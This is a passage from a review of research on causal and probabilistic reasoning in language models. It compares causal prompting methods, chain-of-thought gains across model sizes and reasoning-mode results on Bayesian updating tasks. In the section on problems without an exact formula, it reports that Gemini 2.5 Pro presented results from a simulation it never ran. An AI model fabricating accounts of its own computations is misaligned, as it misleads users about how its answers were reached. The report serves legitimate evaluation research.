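PaLM 2 also had a weaker baseline than the other models. Its input limit forced the researchers to shorten three of the six worked solutions. One of the other three mistakenly removes the link between two variables that the premise describes as correlated. Its final answer is still correct, and one of PC-SubQ's own examples has a similar mistake, so it is hard to tell how much the first mistake affected the comparison.

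PC-SubQ depended little on exact wording. Sgouritsa and colleagues renamed the variables in its subquestions and examples from A, B, C to Z, Y, X, but left the test problems unchanged, and PaLM 2's performance did not drop. It dropped slightly when they paraphrased the causal expressions, for example by replacing "together cause some other variable" with a phrase about a common effect. Models that other researchers had trained on Corr2Cause were much more sensitive to wording. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar report that one fell from an F1 score of 95 to 55 on paraphrased problems, and a version of GPT-3 fell from 86 to 47 on problems with renamed variables.

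PaLM 2 was nearly 100% accurate on problems with two, three or four variables, and less accurate with five or six. The three-variable result is the most informative of the high scores, because every hypothesis in the test set with two or four variables is false, so always answering no to those would be 100% accurate.

Separate subquestions also make mistakes easier to find. In one five-variable problem, PaLM 2 answered the first seven subquestions correctly and produced the right graph. Its only error was in the last step, where it treated an undirected link as a directed one.

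### Four other methods

*C²P* (Causal Chain of Prompting), by Bagheri, Alinejad and colleagues (2024), also borrows from the PC algorithm. The method divides the work into five tasks and nine steps. The model lists the variables, then the relations stated in the text, and builds a table with an entry for every possible link. It then corrects the table using the independencies and colliders, and answers the question. On Corr2Cause, accuracy improved by more than 30.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and 25.9% for Llama 3.1, compared with the same models without C²P. A shorter version, which the models learned from ten examples in the prompt, improved accuracy by about 20% for both.

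As with CausalCoT's figure, these percentages could be percentage points or relative changes. Accuracy is also a poor measure on this test. GPT-4 scored 64.6% in the results Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar cite, so a similar model could gain 20 points by answering "no" every time.

Chen, Singh and colleagues designed CoIn, a five-phase method, for counterfactual questions. For example, suppose a lawn sprinkler runs if the tap is open and either a timer or the owner switches it on. This morning it ran on the timer. Would it have run if the owner had switched it on instead?

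- **Extraction:** the model writes down the rule and the observed facts.
- **Abduction:** it infers what else must have been true. The sprinkler ran, so the tap was open.
- **Intervention:** it sets the timer to off and the owner's switch to on, and leaves the tap open.
- **Forward inference:** it works out the consequences. The sprinkler runs.
- **Backtracking:** it checks every value against the rules again.

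The prompt includes several worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CounterBench, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Standard prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 | 89.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.8 | 64.2 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |
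| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 50.4 | 64.8 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |

CoIn beat CausalCoT by 10 to 31 points on these models, although two older GPT-3 models stayed slightly below chance. CoIn also scored 79.0% on CLadder's counterfactual questions, 14 points more than CausalCoT.

Later results make it less clear what CoIn improved. Clarke and colleagues gave the CounterBench questions to newer models and asked for a one-word answer. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 49% and 53%, even with reasoning turned on. Clarke and colleagues conclude that skill on CLadder does not carry over to other tests. But the CounterBench questions involve at most nine events and simple rules, which models this strong can probably follow. The models may instead have interpreted the questions differently than the test's designers intended. If so, CoIn's worked examples may have helped partly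 by showing how to interpret the questions.

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents G²-Reasoner, a method for questions about everyday causes and effects that can be answered without calculation. It retrieves relevant facts from a small collection of general knowledge, then prompts the model to stay focused on finding the correct causal relationship. The researchers tested four models on five sets of questions, including two from CausalProbe 2024, which they built from recent news articles. Averaged over the 20 combinations, G²-Reasoner was 0.9 points more accurate than direct prompting and 1.2 points more accurate than chain-of-thought prompting, which was slightly worse than direct prompting.

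In *Causal-Audit*, Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026) had small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters build their own causal graphs to judge whether a change makes an outcome more or less likely. The model proposes effects of the change, then effects of those effects, until it reaches the outcome. It then checks each link and weighs the paths that point towards "more" against those that point towards "less". Across three models and three tests, this method was 2 to 34.5 points more accurate than chain-of-thought prompting.

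There are three reasons to doubt the larger gains. First, some baselines were worse than guessing. On one test with two almost equally common answers, Mistral 7B's direct answers were right only 31% of the time. Second, the accuracies are "best-of-multiple-attempts", which can inflate the score of a method whose answers vary. With two attempts per question, random guessing between two answers would produce at least one right answer 75% of the time. Third, the answer key for the medical test comes from associations in patient records. The correct answer is "more" if patients with a certain feature have the disease more often than patients without it. By that rule, the treatment in the first section's example would count as harmful.

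### What does the work?

A causal prompt can help because it contains the right causal procedure, divides the problem into smaller ones, includes worked examples, or makes the model write more. Separating these explanations requires baselines that share some of these features with the causal prompt.

| Study | Plain request for steps | Same causal procedure in a single prompt | Same number of tokens or calls |
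|---|---|---|---|
| Sgouritsa and colleagues | yes | yes | no |
| Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | no | yes | no |
| Chen, Singh and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Chi and colleagues | yes | no | no |
| Lan and colleagues | yes | no | no |

Sgouritsa and colleagues come closest to separating the possible sources of the gain. PC-SubQ, which divides the problem into subquestions, did better than a single prompt with six worked solutions that also followed the PC algorithm, so causal content and worked examples in a single prompt do not account for the whole gain. The rest could come from dividing up the problem, from having 28 short examples instead of six long ones, or from making 16 calls instead of one. Short examples of a single step may be easier to learn from, since each subquestion needs only one rule.

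Chi and colleagues partly separated the effects of the two parts of their method. Retrieved facts alone lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5 points compared with direct prompting, and adding the goal-focused prompt raised it by 1.4 points. The gain apparently came from the goal-focused prompt, although they did not test it without the retrieved facts.

Lan and colleagues provide some evidence that extra calls alone are not enough. They also tested Tree-of-Thought and Graph-of-Thought, two methods with no specifically causal content in which a model explores several lines of reasoning. Both often did worse than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and Lan and colleagues' graph-building method beat them in every case. However, the same doubts about the scores apply here, and the methods used different numbers of calls.

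A fairer test would give the plain request the same amount of computation. For example, a researcher could ask a model for steps 16 times, take the most common answer, and compare the result with PC-SubQ. Shi and colleagues came close to this when they compared repeated answers with cooperating agents, but the agents could also run analyses on simulated data, so their advantage was not due to prompting alone.

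Only Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar tested a causal prompting method on reasoning models. Their baseline is a single prompt that lists the main steps of the PC algorithm and asks the model to reason step by step. Their method uses a separate prompt for each of four stages, and a small program passes each stage's results to the next. On Corr2Cause, the F1 score of OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 66.3 to 83.8, and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 64.6 to 79.8. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs improved from 48.6 to 65.3.

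Dividing up the procedure helped even models that already reason at length. It also increased o3-mini's output from 4,000 tokens per problem to about 11,000, and DeepSeek-R1's from 8,000 to 25,000. The separate prompts also contained more detailed instructions, and the system prompted the model again when an answer had the wrong format. The researchers left o3-mini's reasoning effort at its default. Running the single prompt at higher effort would have shown whether longer reasoning alone could close the gap.

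They also did not try a plain request that leaves out the PC algorithm, so it is unclear whether reasoning models need to be told which procedure to use. On CLadder, at least, a causal prompt has little left to improve. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 answered 81.4% of the questions correctly with its reasoning turned off and 94.7% with it on.

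## Do the gains grow with model size?

In 2022, mainly very large language models did better when they wrote out their steps. Models with 8 billion parameters can now benefit too. Among models from one developer, the larger ones still tend to gain more, but on recent causal questions the gains are only a few percentage points and do not rise steadily with model size. Developers also train models of different sizes differently, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

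### The threshold of 2022

Wei and colleagues compared several sizes of GPT-3 and of two Google models, LaMDA and PaLM. These are some of their results on GSM8K, the harder of the two arithmetic tests described earlier, with eight examples in the prompt:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
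| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

Even in these results, their threshold of about 100 billion parameters looks approximate, because the 62-billion-parameter PaLM gained 20 points, far more than the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. The GPT-3 results are little help in locating where a threshold might lie, because the second-largest model has only 6.7 billion parameters and the largest has 26 times as many.

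The small models wrote fluent but illogical solutions, and they often repeated themselves or never reached a final answer that the researchers could extract. They were also weak at arithmetic. On the MAWPS word problems, the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 scored 16.6% with direct prompting and 19.1% with written steps. The second score rose to 42.7% when a Python program redid the calculations in the model's equations, because UL2 had often set up the right equations and then miscalculated.

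The researchers read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to see what additional size changed. Twenty of the solutions got the meaning of the problem wrong, and 18 left out a step. The largest PaLM avoided a substantial share of both kinds of error. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into pieces 6 inches long. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The larger one converted the length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

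Small models have improved greatly since then. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (November 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on GSM8K. The model scored 73.9% with its built-in reasoning off and 90.5% with it on, while the PaLM model of the same size had scored below 5% with either prompt. The 16.6-point difference is not strictly a gain from prompting, because the model may also write out some steps when its reasoning mode is off. But it shows that a model with 8 billion parameters can make good use of written reasoning on these problems.

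### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Wei and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning an emergent ability, meaning that nobody could have predicted its success by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such sudden improvements in larger models usually come from how researchers score the answers.

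Their explanation starts with the probability p that a model gets a single token right. They assume that p rises smoothly with the number of parameters N:

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0

If an answer counts as correct only when all L of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, then accuracy is about p(N)^L, where p(N) is the probability that a model of size N gets a token right. If p(N) is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for three models of increasing size, their accuracy on five-token answers is 3%, 17% and 59%. This looks like a sudden improvement, but the average number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

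Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on long answers jumped as the models grew, but the same outputs improved smoothly with size when the researchers counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures.

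The argument applies to written solutions too. A GSM8K answer counts only if the final number is right, which usually requires every step to be right, so steady progress on single steps can make the gain rise steeply. This casts doubt on a sharp threshold but not on the gain itself, because the largest PaLM still gets the final number right much more often when it writes out its steps. The metric also does not explain why writing out steps made small models worse, since both prompts used the same scoring.

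Other researchers have found jumps that remain with smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) relates performance to pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during its initial training. On two exam-style tests, accuracy began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. The same was true of the probability the model gave to the correct option and of a measure based on the squared errors of its probabilities. If the jump depends on loss, a small model could reach the threshold with better or longer training, which would fit the progress since 2022.

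The statistic for detecting jumps is also open to dispute. It divides the total improvement by the typical improvement from one model size to the next. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the typical one is 10, which gives 8.5, too low to count as emergence by the criterion Schaeffer and colleagues used, despite the final jump of 70 points. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. An all-or-nothing score could not have produced these changes.

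*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a third explanation, that the jumps come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. This could explain part of the 2022 threshold, because the models tested then had to learn how to write a solution from eight examples. Many later models write out their steps without any examples.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, recommends checking whether a jump in performance remains when the metric, prompt or subset of questions changes. The 100-billion-parameter threshold holds up poorly when the questions change. With chain-of-thought prompting, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM lost 0.8 points on GSM8K but gained 11.6 on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems.

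### METER

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare model sizes on causal questions in detail in *METER*. Their test has 4,145 short passages with three questions each, one per level: causal discovery (here, finding a cause or effect that the passage describes), intervention and counterfactual.

The passages come from four existing collections, mostly of news reports and Wikipedia articles. To limit the use of memorised facts, the researchers kept only the cause-and-effect pairs that three advanced models all judged to be unrelated when they weren't shown the passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote the hypothetical situations and the answer options, and people edited them and removed poor questions.

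Each question has five options, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Of the four wrong options, one contradicts the passage or the question, one has no basis in the passage, one reverses cause and effect, and one is true but irrelevant. Answering the questions doesn't require calculating a probability.

At least one of the official answers is wrong. A passage on medieval Cyprus says that Aimery may have taken the title of king around April or May 1196, because the Pope already called him king in a letter that December. The question asks why he took the title in the spring, and the official answer is the December letter, which came months later. In the passage, "because" introduces the evidence for the date, not the reason for Aimery's decision. The sensible answer is the option marked as a reversal, that Aimery's new title led the Pope to call him king. A model that reasons correctly here will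 be marked wrong. Such mistakes are probably uncommon, since five students averaged 95.8% on causal discovery, 92.8% on interventions and 91.0% on counterfactuals in a sample of 100 passages.

The main comparison across model sizes uses five Qwen3 models. The table gives their accuracy with direct prompting and the gain from adding "Let's think step by step". Both prompts are zero-shot.

| Parameters (billions) | Discovery, direct (%) | Gain | Intervention, direct (%) | Gain | Counterfactual, direct (%) | Gain |
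|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64.5 | −5.1 | 31.3 | −6.4 | 25.9 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 87.0 | −1.5 | 53.5 | −0.4 | 43.3 | −0.8 |
| 8 | 86.3 | −3.6 | 64.5 | −0.1 | 51.4 | +1.7 |
| 14 | 88.0 | −1.2 | 67.5 | +2.4 | 52.1 | +4.7 |
| 32 | 87.3 | −0.7 | 71.5 | +2.9 | 61.1 | +1.7 |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy on causal discovery at every model size. On the other two levels, the smallest model lost several points and the two largest gained a few.

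Some of these differences could be due to the choice of questions. The standard error of a difference between two accuracies near 50%, each from 4,145 separate questions, is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 4,145) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.2 points. For accuracies near 87%, the margin is about 1.5 points. These margins are cautious because both prompts used the same questions. If 20% of the questions were right with one prompt but not the other, the margin would be only 1.4 points. The scores are averages of three runs, but repeating the same questions does not reduce this error.

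By the cautious standard, the losses are clear for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and for the 8-billion model on causal discovery. The 14-billion model clearly gained on interventions and counterfactuals, and the 32-billion model clearly gained on interventions. The two counterfactual gains of 1.7 points are uncertain, and the changes on interventions for the 4- and 8-billion models are indistinguishable from zero.

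The gain from chain-of-thought prompting on counterfactuals fell by 3.1 points between 14 and 32 billion parameters. This drop is probably real, since it slightly exceeds the conservative margin of error of about 3.0 points for a difference between two gains. These results therefore do not support the claim that gains grow steadily with model size.

Li, Huang and colleagues report that when models wrote out their steps, accuracy rose from the smallest model to the largest by 49.5 points on interventions and 41.8 on counterfactuals. With direct prompting, it rose by 40.3 and 35.2 points, so most of the benefit of size did not depend on asking for steps. The gain from writing steps grew by 9.3 and 6.6 points over the whole series, mainly because the smallest model did so badly with them. From 4 to 32 billion parameters, that gain grew by only about 3 points on each level.

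### Other models and prompts in METER

Across model families, the gains also do not simply follow model size. The table shows the gains in percentage points for four other models. The few-shot columns compare examples that include a written explanation with examples that give only the answer.

| Model | Intervention, zero-shot | Intervention, few-shot | Counterfactual, zero-shot | Counterfactual, few-shot |
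|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.2 | −3.1 | +5.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | +1.3 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +2.3 |
| GPT-4o | −2.8 | +0.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.3 |

Llama 3.3 had the largest zero-shot gain on counterfactuals, but examples without reasoning helped it even more, raising its accuracy from 62.1% to 70.8%, compared with 67.4% for zero-shot steps. A solved example could therefore fix part of its problem with the direct prompt, such as failing to recognise what kind of answer the test required. GPT-4o lost accuracy on both counterfactuals and interventions, but only the loss on interventions exceeds the margin of error. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that steps can add noise in models that already have an efficient way to solve the problem.

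Among Qwen3 models with at least 8 billion parameters, few-shot gains on interventions and counterfactuals were small, ranging from −1.6 to +2.0 points. The 4-billion-parameter model lost 3.7 points on interventions and 5.1 on counterfactuals.

Three reasoning models were tested without being prompted to reason step by step. They scored between 90% and 94% on causal discovery. The next table shows their percentage accuracy on the harder levels, along with that of the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next, which lacks the special reasoning training.

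| Model | Intervention, zero-shot | Intervention, few-shot | Counterfactual, zero-shot | Counterfactual, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.2 | 83.8 | 72.1 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.9 | 84.7 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 77.5 | 82.5 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 75.1 | 74.2 | 64.5 | 66.3 |

The two Qwen3-Next models have the same number of parameters. On zero-shot counterfactuals, the Thinking version beat the Instruct version by 6.1 points, or by 4.3 points when the Instruct version also wrote out its steps. The difference in training thus mattered about as much as the largest gain from prompting in the Qwen3 series. Both models have 80 billion parameters but use only about 3 billion for each token, so their size depends on which number is counted.

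### What small and large models get wrong

Li, Huang and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of Qwen3-4B and Gemini 3 Flash, a much more accurate commercial model, by the type of option the model chose. The table shows the percentage of each model's errors that were of each type with the direct zero-shot prompt.

| Wrong option | Qwen3-4B, discovery | Qwen3-4B, intervention | Qwen3-4B, counterfactual | Gemini 3 Flash, discovery | Gemini 3 Flash, intervention | Gemini 3 Flash, counterfactual |
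|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but irrelevant | 55 | 27 | 24 | 46 | 21 | 16 |
| No basis in the passage | 22 | 39 | 37 | 29 | 46 | 51 |
| Contradicts passage or question | 6 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 18 | 26 |
| Reverses cause and effect | 17 | 13 | 5 | 14 | 15 | 7 |

These shares are approximate because the published error counts are up to 14% higher than the accuracy figures imply. On causal discovery, both models mostly picked true facts that were not the cause. On the harder levels, they more often chose something the passage does not support.

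Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, gave fewer unsupported answers than Qwen3-4B, even though they made up a larger share of its errors. Multiplying each share by the model's overall error rate gives unsupported answers to about 15% of all counterfactual questions for Gemini and 21% for Qwen3-4B. The gap is much larger for answers that contradicted the text, at about 8% and 19%.

Prompting Gemini 3 Flash to reason in steps changed the types of errors it made more than its accuracy. On counterfactuals, the share of unsupported answers fell from 51% to 39%, while the share of true but irrelevant answers rose from 16% to 34%. Its accuracy improved by only 0.6 points. The model apparently relied more on the passage but often used the wrong part of it. For Qwen3-4B, the mix of errors changed much less.

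An experiment on Qwen3-4B suggests that the model made little use of the relevant sentences on the harder levels. Blocking the direct flow of information from those sentences to the answer options in the first 24 layers lowered accuracy on causal discovery from 82.7% to 57.9%, but accuracy on interventions stayed at about 53%. However, some information could still have reached the options through the question, which comes after the passage in the prompt.

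### Size and longer calculations

The gain grows more clearly with size when a question requires calculation. Lu and colleagues tested untrained Qwen2.5 models on ten-variable networks, using association, intervention and counterfactual questions. For all three types, accuracy rose with model size under both prompts, but it rose more when the models wrote out their reasoning. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, tried to add up the probabilities step by step but rarely succeeded, while the larger ones derived the formulas more reliably.

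Increasing model size did not fix every weakness. A standard method for these counterfactual questions adds a second copy of the network to represent the imagined case. The researchers found that none of the solutions they read tried this, and explaining the method in the prompt barely changed accuracy.

Reasoning models also improve with size. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) compares models across several reasoning tests. On average, Qwen3-32B was 6.4 points more accurate than Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was 7.4 points more accurate than its 20-billion-parameter version. The Qwen3 averages have error ranges of about 5 points each, so the exact difference between them is uncertain. All four models reason before answering. Without their direct answers, these figures do not show whether the gain from reasoning also grows with model size.

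### What else changes with size

**Training method** varies even within the Qwen3 series. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects the interpretation of words such as "some" and "or", the smaller Qwen3 models were distilled from larger ones, meaning they were trained on the larger models' outputs. The 32-billion-parameter model went through the full reinforcement learning process. In METER, the gain on counterfactuals dropped from the 14-billion to the 32-billion-parameter model, which is also where the training method changes, so the drop could come from training, size or both.

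Model families and generations usually differ in training data and much else. This helps explain how chain-of-thought prompting could raise Llama 3 70B's accuracy on small Bayesian networks but lower Llama 2 70B's. In CaLM, too, size predicted accuracy well only among models from the same developer.

**Following instructions** is harder for very small models. On causal discovery in METER, adding examples that required no reasoning lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 64.5% to 51.8%. Its losses with written steps may therefore come partly from difficulty with more complicated prompts in general. On counterfactuals, its accuracy with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting was 21.0%, about the same as guessing.

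**The length of the reasoning** can matter as much as size. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five tests, including mathematics, science and law school admission questions, with different limits on the number of tokens:

| Reasoning mode | Token limit | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 1,024 | 56.4 |
| On | 1,024 | 56.0 |
| On | 2,048 | 62.6 |
| On | 4,096 | 69.6 |

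With the same token limit, turning on reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy on average, but with four times as many tokens, accuracy was 13.2 points higher. A fixed limit can therefore hide potential gains from reasoning, and a comparison of model sizes is hard to interpret if one model runs out of tokens more often than another.

A model's **starting accuracy** also limits how much it can gain. The largest PaLM model gained nothing on one-step problems, where it started at 94.1%, but gained 52.5 points on MultiArith, where it started at 42.2%. On causal discovery in METER, Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters scored at least 86% with direct prompting, so they could gain at most 14 points. An accurate large model may gain less than a smaller one because it has fewer mistakes to correct.

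The pattern is similar for judgements that have no single right answer. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, asked more than 20 models eleven questions about two causes of the same effect, without stating any probabilities. They compared the models' estimates with those of 48 students, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when both put the answers in the same order. Writing out reasoning steps raised the correlation for the models that had agreed least with the students, to as high as about 0.85. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached that level with direct prompting and gained little or nothing from the steps.

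Agreement with people is not the same as being right, since the students showed less explaining away than most of the models did. Dettki and colleagues therefore also measured whether each model's answers were consistent with a single Bayesian network, in which the probability of the effect is

P(E | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the causes' strengths, and b is the probability of the effect when both causes are absent. The researchers fitted the network to ten of a model's eleven answers and used it to predict the other. Written steps made these predictions more accurate, especially when the prompt contained irrelevant sentences. A model that has little to gain from written steps on a question without irrelevant sentences may therefore still benefit when they are added.

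## What changes when models are trained to reason?

Models trained to reason can work out exact probabilities that the same models get badly wrong when they have to answer immediately. This improvement comes from the built-in reasoning mode, not from prompting the models to write out steps. Further training on causal problems also helps, though mainly in models that could already solve some of them. Even the newest models often fail when they have to choose their own experiments.

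### Measuring the distance from Bayes' theorem

The clearest comparison comes from *From Prompts to Posteriors*, the study of Bayesian updating mentioned earlier. In its main test, ProteinWorld, a model has to identify an invented protein from experimental results. The prompt gives each protein's starting probability (the prior), the distribution of every attribute for each protein, and the results so far. The model must then give the updated probabilities (the posterior). Each world has new names and random numbers, so memorised facts don't help.

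In a small example, four proteins are equally likely before an experiment measures an attribute called the Helix-Torsion Index at −1.4657. The index follows a bell curve with mean −0.7836 and variance 0.4302 for Xylocorein, and with mean 0.9432 and variance 0.8075 for Nebulase. The height of the curve at the measured value is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. The posterior probability of Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, gave 0.643 with reasoning off and the correct 0.967 with reasoning on.

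The researchers measure such errors by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the exact posterior and q is the model's, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(h) × ln[p(h) / q(h)]

where the sum runs over all hypotheses h. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. For Gemma's answer without reasoning, it is

0.967 × ln(0.967 / 0.643) + 0.033 × ln(0.033 / 0.357) ≈ 0.395 − 0.079 ≈ 0.32

This measure heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still possible. This suits the task because, under Bayes' theorem, no later evidence can raise a probability of zero.

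The full test had five worlds, each with eight proteins and six available experiments. The researchers also used the game of 20 Questions, with animals. There is no official probability that a given animal fits a question, so they measured each model's consistency rather than its accuracy. They compared the model's overall probabilities with those that Bayes' theorem gives from its own answers to single questions.

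Without reasoning, all five open-weight models gave probabilities far from the Bayesian posterior after a few experiments. When the models also chose the experiments, the average probability they gave to the true answer was more than 30 percentage points lower than that of an exact Bayesian method that chose its own experiments.

Three of the models, with 26 to 35 billion parameters, have a reasoning mode. Turning it on brought the divergence close to zero on the simple version of ProteinWorld, however many experiments the model had seen. Gemma 4 31B matched the exact method throughout. The few remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model ran out of tokens. In 20 Questions, the improvement was large but incomplete, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

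Part of the improvement in 20 Questions could come from how the researchers obtained the probabilities. The reasoning models wrote down a number, while for the other models the researchers used the probability of the token "Yes". On ProteinWorld, the models without reasoning had only enough tokens to state their probabilities, so the results do not show how well they would have done if prompted to write out steps with the reasoning mode off.

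Models that reason can also still give inconsistent probabilities in separate conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election in one conversation, and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would win in another. These add up to 105%, so anyone who bet on both outcomes at those odds would be certain to lose money. For almost every combination of model and probability rule, more than half of the checks across conversations found an inconsistency. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

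### Problems without an exact formula

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on each other in complicated ways and the experiments are noisy, so no formula gives the posterior. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation. As mentioned earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results on this version from a simulation it had not run.

The researchers tried two remedies on one example with four proteins. In one run they told the model not to simulate, and in another they gave it a Python environment. They took the reference values from their own simulation.

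| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The instruction stopped the model from inventing results but made its answer worse. The model reasoned from the average value of an attribute for each protein and ignored how much the attribute varies, so it ruled out two proteins even though there was a 42% chance that one of them was right. When zero probabilities are replaced with one in a million, as in the study, the divergence rises from about 1.1 to 4.9.

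With Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein, and the divergence fell to about 0.001. Across all the hard worlds, the model with Python matched the exact method. Code had also helped GPT-4 on BLInD's larger networks, but that prompt included worked examples of the programs, whereas Gemini chose the method and wrote the program without any.

Not all reasoning models invent results. Gemma 4 31B detected that it could not run code and went straight to approximating by hand.

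### Wrong beliefs and wrong decisions

A doctor who knows the probability of a disease still has to decide whether to treat it, and that decision depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in the probability from errors in the decision.

Suppose the penalty is 7 for a wrong "yes" and 3 for a wrong "no", and the true probability of "yes" is 0.6. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 for answering "yes" and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for answering "no", so "no" is better. If a model estimates the probability at 0.75, "yes" appears to have the lower expected penalty (1.75 against 2.25), but choosing it adds 1.0 to the true expected penalty. The researchers divide this by the largest possible penalty, 7, to get a belief loss of 0.14. If the model instead estimates 0.6 correctly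 but still answers "yes", the same 0.14 counts as an optimization residual. The residual is negative when a model's decision is better than the one its stated probability implies. Total regret is the sum of the belief loss and the residual.

The test prompt lists past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. The model must estimate the probability of a positive outcome for a new case and, in separate conversations, make decisions under nine pairs of costs. Each reply must be a single line with no extra text, so any reasoning has to happen in the model's built-in reasoning mode.

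With no features or one feature, GPT-5.5 made no errors at medium reasoning effort. With three and five features, the average regret was as follows:

| Model and mode | Total, 3 features | Belief | Decision | Total, 5 features | Belief | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
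| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.000 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

Reasoning helped the two OpenAI models mainly by improving their decisions. It made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already made good decisions without it. In a further experiment, GPT-5.5 received its own stated probabilities and the costs, but not the data, so finding the option with the lower expected cost took only two multiplications and a comparison. GPT-5.5 always chose correctly with reasoning, but only 87.7% of the time without it.

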